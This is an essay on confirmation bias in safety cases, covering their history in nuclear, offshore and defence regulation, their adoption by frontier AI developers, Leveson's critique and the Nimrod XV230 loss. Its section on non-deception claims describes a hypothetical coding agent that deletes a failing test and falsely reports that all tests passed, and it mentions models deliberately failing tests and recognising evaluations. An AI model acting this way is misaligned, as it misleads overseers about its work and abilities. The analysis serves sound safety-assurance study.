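# Confirmation bias in AI developers' safety cases, and what a standard could require against it

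## What is a safety case, and who writes it?

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to use for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, often because regulators require one before the system can operate. Since 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to adopt the format. The organisation that built the system and wants to operate it usually writes the case, which makes sense because it knows the system best. But it also starts with a conclusion in mind, and critics of the format worry about confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and weigh information in ways that favour existing beliefs.

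A widely quoted definition, from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, started from that definition in its 2024 work on AI. Nobody can show that a reactor or an aircraft carries no risk, so in practice "safe" means that the risk falls below a level someone has agreed to accept. The argument also holds only for the setting it describes, so an argument that a chatbot is safe behind its developer's own filters no longer holds once the developer publishes the model for anyone to download.

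### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Engineers often call the objective the top claim and the scope the context.

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) mentions an aircraft component that engineers might argue is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between the two. Suppose the component is a brake controller. The top claim is that the controller is safe on a particular type of airliner, and three sub-claims support it, one for each mode of operation. Evidence for the ground sub-claim might include the results of test stops on wet and dry runways, and evidence for the air sub-claim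 might include an analysis showing that no single fault can lock the wheels before touchdown. The context specifies the type of airliner, its maximum weight and the maintenance the airline must carry out. The argument that joins these parts is that the aircraft is always in one of the three modes, so a controller that is safe in each of them is safe in all of its operation.

That step is easy to overlook because it is short, but without it the engineers would have only a folder of test reports. It assumes, as Rushby points out, that no other mode exists. An aircraft on jacks in a hangar, with its wheels off the floor and a mechanic's hands in the brakes, is arguably in none of the three modes. If so, the safety case fails even though every test result in it is correct.

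Real safety cases have many more layers, in which each sub-claim rests on further sub-claims until the chain ends in evidence. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, using one of two standard notations, Goal Structuring Notation from the University of York or Claims-Argument-Evidence from the consultancy Adelard. Most steps are what Rushby calls inductive, meaning that the evidence strongly suggests the claim is true but cannot guarantee it. Logicians have a settled test for whether a proof is sound, but there is no generally accepted method for grading an inductive argument. The people who write and review the case must therefore judge whether the evidence is enough.

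### Rules and goals

Older safety law mostly told companies what to do. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the mine's only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated underground. Parliament responded by requiring every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. In prescriptive regulation like this, lawmakers choose the safeguard and an inspector checks for it, in this case by counting shafts and outlets. But lawmakers can only prescribe safeguards against accidents they already know about.

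A goal-based standard states what must be shown and leaves the developer to choose how to show it. In Britain the idea owes most to a committee under Lord Robens, whose 1972 report on health and safety law held that those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods. When a regulator stops prescribing the method, the developer has to explain why its method is good enough, because it chose the method and holds the design data. Rushby describes a gradual shift of responsibility to developers. Early rules specified the safeguard itself. Later standards left the design to the developer but listed the evidence to submit. Under a safety case regime, the developer also selects the evidence and must justify the selection with an explicit argument.

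Airborne software is at the middle stage. Its main guideline, DO-178C, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit argument for why meeting them makes the software fit to fly. Rushby tried to write the part of the missing argument that supports the claim that the software's requirements correctly represent those of the aircraft system. For this claim to hold, the software's requirements must include everything in the system's requirements and add nothing extra. He found an objective whose title matched the second condition but whose text described a check in the opposite direction. He noticed the mismatch because he was trying to set out the argument, and supporters of safety cases say that exposing such problems is much of the format's value.

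Buhl and colleagues compare rules with safety cases for AI and find drawbacks to both. Rules are usually public and short enough for outsiders to scrutinise, and a regulator can apply them consistently. But they go out of date, and their writers know less about the technology than the companies do. A safety case can adapt as the technology changes, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer, since reviewers are supposed to treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. It may also be long, technical and partly secret, and because review is subjective, an inadequate safety case will sometimes pass. They think the conditions favouring safety cases largely hold for the most advanced AI, because experts have little confidence in any precise list of precautions, expertise is concentrated in the companies, and there are few companies to supervise.

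### From reactors to language models

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry after the 1957 Windscale reactor accident and became a legal requirement in 1965. Early safety cases were prose narratives about a plant's design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s Britain considered buying an American reactor type that relied more heavily on computers, including for emergency shutdown. Engineers had no good way to fit computer systems into the narrative, so they required an argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals. Even so, three British researchers who studied industrial safety cases in 1995 reported that they always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to find the argument.

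The method spread to other industries after accidents. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy followed soon after. The European Community then required operators of hazardous plants to produce a "safety report". Offshore oil remained under an older permit system until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended goal-based safety cases. Barrell (1992), then head of the UK's offshore safety regulator, described the regulations his office was drafting to put the recommendation into law.

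Rushby reports that reportable accidents in the UK offshore industry fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade. This figure does not isolate the effect of safety cases, because Barrell's office was planning a wider programme of legal reform in the same years. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in the field and are sympathetic to the method, call the evidence for its value poor. Most of that evidence consists of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of single projects.

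In the UK, new defence and rail systems now need a safety case before approval, as nuclear ones do, and car makers have also adopted the method. One notorious defence accident was the loss of the RAF's Nimrod XV230, which Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, called an accident waiting to happen.

Safety cases reached frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024. That March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one, that it is trustworthy despite being able to cause one, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. Buhl and colleagues later sketched an example. Its top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, which they define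 as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The example argues that the model lacks the necessary capabilities, and its evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside testers. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sound. Also in 2024, AISI made safety cases a research programme. Its *Safety Cases* page lists work from a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks (December 2024) to an example concerning safeguards against misuse (June 2025).

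Some specialists from the older industries object to how AI developers have adapted the safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that an engineering safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service, while most AI versions are arguments that a finished model is safe to release. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues both justify using the format by its record in other industries, but that justification is weaker if AI developers leave out the practices that produced the record.

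Developers use several names for their safety documents, and the documents differ. A system card accompanies a model's release and presents the developer's tests and their results, but it doesn't have to argue for a top claim. A risk report, as Anthropic uses the term, assesses how far the company's AI systems pose catastrophic risks, given both what the systems can do and the protections around them. It comes closer to a safety case, but its purpose is to estimate how large a risk is, whereas a safety case commits the developer to the claim that the risk is small enough. OpenAI now uses the term "safety case". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called such cases an "aspirational north star" for training runs, and in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced.

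### The non-deception claim

A developer may need to claim that a model does not knowingly mislead its developers, overseers or users about its aims, abilities or actions. This non-deception claim has no close counterpart in a safety case for a reactor or a brake controller.

The word "knowingly" separates deception from ordinary error. A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a treaty because its training data had the wrong year has made a mistake. A coding agent, by contrast, might delete a failing test, record the deletion in its working notes, and then tell the user that every test passed. The report is false, and the notes show that the model had the correct information when it wrote the report. A developer who makes a non-deception claim asserts that the model does not mislead people in this way. Accuracy scores cannot establish this, since a model could be right about nearly everything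 and still mislead its developers about the few things that matter.

An inability claim is about what a model could do if it tried. AISI's published template for cyberattacks uses this kind of claim, and testers can gather evidence for it by setting the model hard tasks, giving it all the help they can and recording where it fails. The same approach is of limited use for deception in general, because any model that can write a plausible paragraph can write a false one. The developer instead has to show that the model does not mislead people even though it could. Inability claims also depend partly on non-deception claims, because if a model fails a test on purpose, the failure is not evidence that it lacks the ability.

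Researchers have no agreed measure of non-deception. Testers can count a model's false statements, but to count its lies they would need to know what the model held to be true and why its answer differed. There is no accepted way to determine either from the model's outputs or its internal activity. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, which can make its test behaviour unrepresentative.

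### Authors, reviewers and regulators

A team inside the developer writes the safety case for an AI model. Its members want the model to be safe, and they also want it approved, preferably on schedule, because their colleagues have spent months and a great deal of money on it by the time the case is due.

Internal reviewers work for the same company but outside that team. They want to find mistakes before those mistakes cause an accident or reach the press, but they also have to keep working with the people who made them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

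External reviewers, such as auditors, academics or government institutes, want enough access to form their own judgement and a reputation for independence. Those who work for a fee may also want to be hired again. It matters a lot who picks them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on choosing external reviewers for its risk reports. According to Anthropic's list of policy changes, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to be independent of the company's management, has had the power since April 2026 to request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers.

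A regulator wants to make a decision it can defend in public if something goes wrong, but it has less information and fewer specialists than the developer. In the nuclear industry, the regulator can refuse a licence until the safety case satisfies it. AI developers face lighter duties. OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, neither of which requires a developer to get a safety case approved by an official before releasing a model. So for most AI models, the person who reads the safety case and decides is an executive of the company that wrote it.

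## Why might writing a safety case bias its author?

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT who studies accidents in complex engineered systems, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe, and "assurance case" as the broader term. She drew the distinction to avoid confusion, but it also reflects her objection that anyone assigned to write a safety case is given its conclusion at the start.

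In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list thread about an opinion piece in that newspaper, Leveson (2014) explained how she came to write the paper. She was a consultant to the US presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people were suggesting that safety cases would solve the industry's problems. She read everything she could find on safety cases and decided that the United States should not base its regulation on them.

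Leveson argues in a set of lecture slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, that people focus on evidence that fits their goal and interpret it to fit. If the goal is to prove that a system is safe, they will concentrate on evidence of safety and build an argument from it. They will succeed even if the system is unsafe, because it is always possible to produce evidence of safety. For example, a drilling rig may operate for years without incident before it explodes.

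Leveson thinks reviewers suffer from the same bias as authors, so they may not catch it. Unless something counters this bias, she expects safety cases to work less well than detailed rules based on past accidents. She would rather have certifiers try to show that a system is unsafe.

Some of Leveson's opponents accept her concern about confirmation bias. Peter Wilkinson helped develop Britain's offshore safety case regime at the regulator after the Piper Alpha disaster. His *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls her paper "ultimately flawed" but says it makes important points about confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some objections to safety cases as resting on false premises, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible.

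Accident statistics do not settle whether Leveson's critique of safety cases is right. Her paper stated that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that the published North Sea data did not support the claim. Major accidents are also too rare, and have too many causes, to isolate the effect of a safety case. Leveson later called it "dicey at best" to tie countries' accident rates to their styles of regulation, though she also pointed out that civil aviation has an excellent record without safety cases. The evidence for her critique therefore has to come mostly from psychology and from studies of engineers at work.

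### What psychologists have found

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, which they had to discover. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would tell them whether each set obeyed it. They were to announce the rule only when they felt confident. A student who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would typically propose 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" each time. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of the 29 got it right with their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced at least two, and one never announced a rule. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the student's mistake, because Wason would have answered "yes" to a set that broke the suspected rule.

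Later psychologists pointed out that it is often sensible to try cases you expect to fit. The strategy failed here because the students' guess was narrower than the experimenter's rule, so every example of their rule was also an example of his. A dangerous safety claim is usually too broad, covering situations in which the system is not safe. Testing situations the claim covers can then expose the error, as long as the tester chooses ones where failure is likely. An engineer who wrongly claims that a brake controller works on every runway could disprove the claim by testing it on a wet one. If she keeps testing on dry runways in mild weather, she is doing much the same as the student who follows 8, 10, 12 with 20, 22, 24.

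In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper studied what people do with evidence once they have it. They recruited 48 students, half who supported the death penalty and believed it deterred murder, and half who opposed it and doubted that it did. Every student read about two studies invented by the experimenters, one that found a deterrent effect and one that did not. One design compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with different laws. The experimenters varied which design produced which result, so they could tell whether students were responding to the method or to the finding.

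The students judged the studies mostly by their findings. They rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing, and they found faults in the other one. Both groups also said they were more convinced of their original view after reading the same material. This second result is less secure, because the students were estimating how far their own opinions had moved, and later experiments that measured opinions directly have often found no such movement. The uneven scrutiny is more relevant to safety cases anyway, since an author has to decide which test results to trust.

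Psychologists now use "confirmation bias" as a general term for several habits that give a belief more support than it deserves. They distinguish these habits from deliberate case-building, such as a barrister knowingly leaving out the evidence against her client. A biased person selects evidence in the same way, but without intending to. A safety case author may select evidence both deliberately and unintentionally, because the job requires a one-sided argument and includes no later reminder that it was one-sided.

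### Choosing tests and reading results

Researchers who watched software testers at work and in the laboratory found that the testers were about four times as likely to choose tests that make the code run as tests that break it. Other researchers measured confirmation bias in software developers and found that groups with more of it produced code with more defects. Engineers with high bias scores also let more defects reach release in the modules they tested.

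These studies are the closest evidence available on how engineers behave, but they give Leveson's critique limited support. The link between bias scores and defects is a correlation, and weaker engineers might do badly at both the psychologist's puzzles and the code. More importantly, the participants were testing software, not writing safety cases. To show that the safety case format causes bias, researchers would have to compare engineers who write safety cases with similar engineers who do not.

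Bias can also enter after the tests are over. In a 2014 discussion on the same mailing list, safety researcher Denis Besnard described a fatal air crash in which the crew had an engine fault and shut down the wrong engine. The vibration then dropped, which seemed to confirm their diagnosis. Besnard explains in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that the drop came only from the erratic behaviour of the faulty engine, which they were now relying on. He says he has seen people overweight confirming evidence in the same way in many reasoning tasks, particularly troubleshooting.

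*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, describes a hypothetical author who has spent months or years on a safety case and then learns that the equipment is failing in service more often than the analysis predicted. The author dismisses the report without proper consideration because it contradicts an established conclusion. The guidance also warns authors not to rely on a test team's own conclusions, since someone who expects a result can misread the data without noticing.

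A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much damage selective reporting can do. Suppose a team is testing whether a model is honest. An honest model passes each test with probability 0.95. A deceptive model behaves well most of the time, so it passes each test with probability 0.70. The tests are independent, and before seeing any results a reviewer thinks honesty and deception are equally likely.

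The safety case lists five passes and no other tests. An honest model would pass five tests in a row with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, and a deceptive model would do so with probability 0.70⁵, or about 0.17. The reviewer's belief that the model is honest should therefore rise from 50 per cent to 0.77 ÷ (0.77 + 0.17), which is about 82 per cent.

In fact the team ran ten tests, and the model passed seven. Each pass multiplies the odds that the model is honest by 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36. Each failure multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or one sixth, so a single failure cancels nearly six passes. Seven passes and three failures turn even odds into odds of about 1 to 25, so the reviewer should put the probability of honesty at about 4 per cent, even though everything the safety case said about the five tests was true.

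The team could mislead the reviewer this badly without meaning to. Suppose its members look into each failure and find a plausible excuse for it, such as a badly worded prompt, a grading error, or a scenario too artificial to count. They drop those three tests and report that the model passed all seven valid ones, which would put the reviewer's belief at about 89 per cent. If the excuses are sound, 89 per cent is correct. But a badly worded prompt can also produce a meaningless pass, and the team never checked the passes for such flaws. Lord, Ross and Lepper found this uneven scrutiny in their students. The reviewer cannot detect it from the document, because the passes look the same whether or not the team checked them.

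### The wording of the claim

Someone has to write a safety case's main claim before the author chooses evidence to support it. SCSC suggests that official definitions of a safety case push this claim towards a favourable verdict. The UK's Military Aviation Authority defines a safety case as a structured argument that an air system is safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's definition instead calls for documents that describe the hazards, the possible faults and accidents, and the reasonably practicable measures to prevent or limit harm. An author using the nuclear definition has less need to reach a favourable verdict.

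Richard Hawkins of the University of York thinks authors can keep the positive claim if they state it in order to assess whether it holds, rather than assuming that it does. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of an insulin pump whose top claim is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". Hawkins's attitude is the right one, but it's hard to know whether an author has it, because the finished document has the same top claim either way.

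SCSC goes further and argues that a well-built safety case succeeds even when it shows that the system has not met its top claim, since stakeholders badly need to know that. This is a reasonable view of the document's purpose, but a developer who needs a safety case to release a product will probably not count that result as a success.

A claim's scope can also make it easier to defend. In Hawkins's example, "routine use" means use as the treatment guidelines describe it, which is a sensible limit that he states explicitly. But an author who finds an awkward hazard can often narrow the claim to exclude it. The narrower claim may be true, yet a reader who remembers only that the pump is "adequately safe" will have the wrong idea of how safe it is.

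The diagrams engineers use for safety cases might add to the bias. In Goal Structuring Notation, the author first writes the top claim as a positive statement, then works downwards looking for support. After his inquiry into the loss of the Nimrod aircraft, Haddon-Cave warned that people who use such techniques can end up assuming the conclusion.

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, started from the view that an untainted safety case is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. He was concerned about railways, cars and medical devices, where safety cases were already mandatory or becoming so. He tested experimentally whether the notation influences the structure of the argument. Even a strong effect on structure would not show whether authors overlook more hazards with one notation than with another, which a regulator would need to know before preferring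 a notation.

Engineers at BlackBerry QNX, a supplier of software for safety-critical products, write that there is "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias, and the company has traditionally prepared two assurance arguments for this reason. They also say that the notation has limited means of expressing doubt. An author can colour a claim yellow to signal that counter-evidence exists, but the notation provides no way to work out how that evidence affects the rest of the argument. This second complaint seems stronger, and it doesn't depend on any experiment.

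### The reviewer's starting point

A reviewer usually begins with the finished argument, after the author has decided which hazards to discuss, how to divide up the claim and which results to include. The reviewer can check every step and still never think of a hazard the author left out. Psychologists call the tendency to stay close to one's starting point anchoring, and a long, orderly document that concludes the system is safe is a strong anchor.

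Reviewers who lack expertise are even less able to challenge a safety case. Leveson recalls a European regulator telling her that he could not do his job without probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate the chance of each kind of accident. The systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so they accepted the applicants' calculations that the systems would meet their targets. Leveson asked how regulators could know that the calculations were even reasonable without understanding the designs, and the regulator had no answer.

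Wilkinson thinks the remedy is a strong regulator, and he complains that Leveson's paper gives the regulator too little attention. He says confirmation bias is why the British and Australian offshore regimes emphasize rigorous challenge so heavily, and that their regulators have had better status and pay than American ones.

Judging by Leveson's staffing figures, she and Wilkinson may agree on more than it seems. By her count, Norway had about 100 people, each with a master's degree or equivalent training, to audit 105 offshore installations, and Britain had roughly one inspector for each rig. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. Wilkinson's remedy is plausible where a regulator is staffed as well as Norway's. Leveson worries that a country could adopt the safety case without hiring the people to challenge it.

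Reviewers may also find it easier to see bias in the author than in themselves. In research on software teams, professionals identified more cognitive biases in other people's judgements than in their own. A reviewer who understands confirmation bias might therefore be suspicious of the author's reasoning but think too little about how the author's conclusion has shaped the reviewer's own reasoning.

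### Commercial incentive

An author who knows about three failed tests and leaves them out because the product ships on Friday has a motive, not a cognitive bias. Her safety case looks the same as one with an honest mistake, but deliberate omission and unconscious bias call for different responses. Training might help someone who selects evidence without noticing, but it won't stop someone who does it on purpose and may even make her better at it.

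Leveson suspects that commercial motives affect companies' support for safety cases as well as how they write them. After calls about her paper from government employees, company lawyers and engineers, she concluded that some of the American companies promoting safety cases wanted to escape the procedural standards they already had to follow. They seemed to expect that they could write whatever they liked in a safety case and save the time and money needed for rigorous hazard analysis. She says these companies were mainly in industries without a good record on safety culture, and she presents all this as personal experience.

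Wilkinson rejects this as an account of Britain. Safety cases came to the North Sea because of Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha, and they were neither cheap nor easy for companies to write. Both views may be right. A regime that began as a demanding response to a disaster in one country could attract companies elsewhere for worse reasons, particularly if they expected a weaker regulator.

Hawkins criticises the practice of writing the safety case after development has finished, when it can no longer influence the design and there is more pressure to show that the system is safe. A serious flaw found early can be fixed during development, but one found at the end means a delay that someone will have to explain to management. When a whole organisation works this way, the result can be what MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees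 spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe.

### Is "confirmation bias" the right name?

In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Peter Ladkin (2014) objects to this use of the psychological term and defines confirmation bias narrowly. You believe something, act as if it were true, experience the world as if it were true, and for that reason alone come to believe it more strongly. His example is a vicar who regularly rides a bicycle with poor brakes at speed across a main street. No car has ever been in the way, and each safe arrival makes the ride seem safer than it is.

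Ladkin argues that, on this definition, the question of confirmation bias does not arise for safety cases in the way critics suggest. If people experience the world as though the safety case were true, the engineers have achieved their goal. He also thinks it is hard to maintain that someone was biased if they reached the truth by more than luck.

Leveson replied that this is not the definition in the psychology literature, and that Ladkin had apparently made up a narrow one and then concluded that the phenomenon was narrow. Her argument about the definition is stronger, since the experiments described above are about how people search for and judge evidence, and both go beyond Ladkin's four steps. A correct conclusion also doesn't excuse bad reasoning. If the model in the invented example happens to be honest, the team that looked for excuses only when the model failed has still handled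 its evidence badly.

Ladkin's better argument does not depend on the definition. Assessors read much the same arguments and supporting evidence, and perhaps talk to the people who produced them, whether or not the regime uses safety cases. He knows of companies that submit the same case for the same equipment to civil aerospace certifiers and to safety case regulators. If reading these documents biases people, it should bias them equally under both systems. He works closely with between six and a dozen assessors and sees no difference in how they approach the two systems.

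This is one person's impression of a few colleagues, but the reasoning is sound for reviewers. It is less convincing for authors, because a rule that lists the tests an engineer must run limits her freedom to choose favourable ones, and a safety case regime gives that freedom back. Detailed rules can also assume safety in their own way, though. Wilkinson notes that they amount to telling engineers they will be safe if they follow the rules.

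Ladkin acknowledges that people accept safety cases for bad reasons. He writes that when a reader faces hundreds of pages and doesn't understand half of them, belief becomes "close to a matter of faith". He agrees that accepting a document because dedicated and honest colleagues put a huge amount of work into it is a bias, and he thinks it deserves its own name. He also criticizes an international standard, IEC 61508, which allows engineers to reuse old software if they have "adequate documentation" of its safe record. Most people do not know what counts as adequate, and Ladkin says this puts assessors under pressure to accept less than they should. His remedy is to spell out the evidence that the standard requires.

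Defenders of safety cases can concede nearly all of this and still defend the document, because courts rely on one-sided documents from advocates every day. SCSC compares safety cases to trials, in which the prosecution and the defence present separate cases and the judge and jury hear both. By that comparison, a safety case that argues only for safety may be perfectly acceptable. But the opposing case is missing, and the guidance says it must exist in some form and reach the person who decides.

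Writing a one-sided document can also help its author. In his reply to Leveson, Tracy White, an engineer who works under a safety case regime, complained of people from rule-based backgrounds who argue only that the system is safe because they did x, y and z. He thought a safety case should make them explain why those steps are enough. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review of Britain's offshore regime by the consultancy Vectra, which found that some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before preparing a safety case.

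How much it helps to read a safety case as advocacy depends on what the author left out. In the invented example, suppose the reviewer knows that the team ran ten tests and would have reported five passes whenever it had them. An honest model would almost always pass at least five tests, but a deceptive one would also do so about 95 per cent of the time. The reviewer's belief in the model's honesty should therefore rise only from 50 to about 51 per cent. That is far better than 82 per cent, but to reach 4 per cent the reviewer would have to see the three failures.

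## Have safety cases gone wrong this way in regulated industries?

The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for Nimrod XV230, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The fire started soon after the aircraft refuelled in mid-air. The crew sent a mayday and turned for Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning. They had no chance of controlling the fire because it broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*).

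An RAF Board of Inquiry worked out the probable physical cause in seven months, even though most of the wreckage had disappeared. The defence secretary then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases, to find out why nobody had prevented the crash. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent it.

### What the Nimrod's safety case missed

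The Nimrod was a military version of the Comet airliner, and XV230 entered service in 1969. Engineers created the danger in three stages. In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted a duct that carried very hot air through the lower fuselage. In about 1979, British Aerospace connected a cooling system to the duct. In about 1989, it made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature. After that, fuel that overflowed during refuelling could collect in a bay beside one of the tanks and touch a pipe at around 400 degrees.

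BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built and modified the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

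Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, in which Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" (unresolved) and 30 per cent "Unclassified" (unrated). Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was in both groups. BAE's engineers had therefore recorded the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft without properly assessing it.

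At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. The Ministry team had put a relatively junior person in charge without proper supervision and did not read BAE's reports carefully. The team signed off the work, then had to deal with the remaining hazards itself, and rated one of them, H73, "Tolerable".

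QinetiQ's job was to catch this kind of error. It never clarified its role, and it sent someone poorly briefed to the critical handover meeting, where its representatives asked no intelligent questions. It then signed off BAE's work although nobody at QinetiQ had read any of BAE's reports. Some standards grade reviewers by independence and would count QinetiQ's separation from BAE in its favour, but that separation was no safeguard when nobody had read the reports.

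The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could have helped, but Haddon-Cave told a nuclear industry conference in 2017 that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had any part in writing the safety case, and very few there knew it existed. He also noted that the safety case did not address the missing fire suppression in the bay where the fire started, despite the obvious danger of having fuel so close to a very hot pipe.

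BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). It also maintained that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The physical evidence does leave some doubt about where the fuel came from. Haddon-Cave thought the most likely source was an overflow during refuelling, and the next most likely a leaking coupling. He had no doubt about what ignited the fuel, so H73 was the right hazard to worry about whichever source was correct.

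### How much of the failure was confirmation bias?

The best evidence of bias in the Nimrod safety case is Haddon-Cave's finding that those involved widely assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption turned the safety case into a box-ticking exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights his description of the work as "archaeological". The engineers looked for old design documents that would demonstrate the aircraft's safety, not for gaps in it.

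Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but it is much weaker than it sounds when the accident is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a catastrophic fire. If fires happen at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*), which falls to about 5 per cent when *rn* equals 3. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the record rules out only rates above one fire per 100,000 hours. The clean record is therefore just about compatible with a rate that nobody would call safe, since a fleet flying 10,000 hours a year at that rate would lose an aircraft to fire about once a decade.

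The Nimrod's record was even weaker evidence, because the aircraft and its use had changed. Its early years came before the refuelling modification, and in later years its parts were ageing and it was used much more heavily over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

The record also included warnings. People had come to accept the fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s as normal. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, a copy of one of the review's chapters, faults the fleet's managers for not monitoring trends in leaks and not analysing earlier duct failures. People counted the years without a disaster as evidence of safety but didn't count the leaks as evidence against it, which is close to what psychologists mean by confirmation bias.

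Much of the rest was not confirmation bias. Haddon-Cave judged that BAE's failure to disclose the open hazards was deliberate, which makes it concealment. The many factual errors in the analysis look like poor work. QinetiQ's representatives hadn't read BAE's reports, so bias could not have led them to misread them.

Financial pressure and upheaval also played a part. The defence organisation that supported aircraft was trying to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years. Haddon-Cave quotes a former senior RAF officer as saying that people once had to be on top of airworthiness to get ahead, but by 2004 had to be on top of their budgets.

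Even if everyone had begun with an open mind, BAE would still have had a commercial reason to hide unfinished work, and the Ministry would still have been short of money and attention. It is harder to tell whether the "Tolerable" rating for H73 came from a belief that the aircraft was safe. A team with that belief would find the rating easy to accept, but so would a careless team with no opinion. The belief probably did its damage earlier, by making the shortcuts seem harmless and by making people less likely to read a long report when they thought they knew its conclusion.

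So the Nimrod case supports Leveson's critique less directly than its reputation suggests. She worries about engineers who collect favourable evidence and build a convincing argument from it. The Nimrod's engineers collected too little evidence of any kind, and their argument would not have convinced anyone who read it. A requirement to search for contrary evidence might not have prevented the loss of XV230, since H73 was already in the file.

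The Nimrod's age made things worse. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* points out that BAE and the Ministry prepared the safety case retrospectively. By 2001 the aircraft had been flying for three decades and the RAF depended on it, so a finding that it was unsafe would have been extremely unwelcome and would have come too late to change the basic design. Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety specialists at the University of York, that it is counter-productive to reconstruct the safety case somebody should have written when the system was new.

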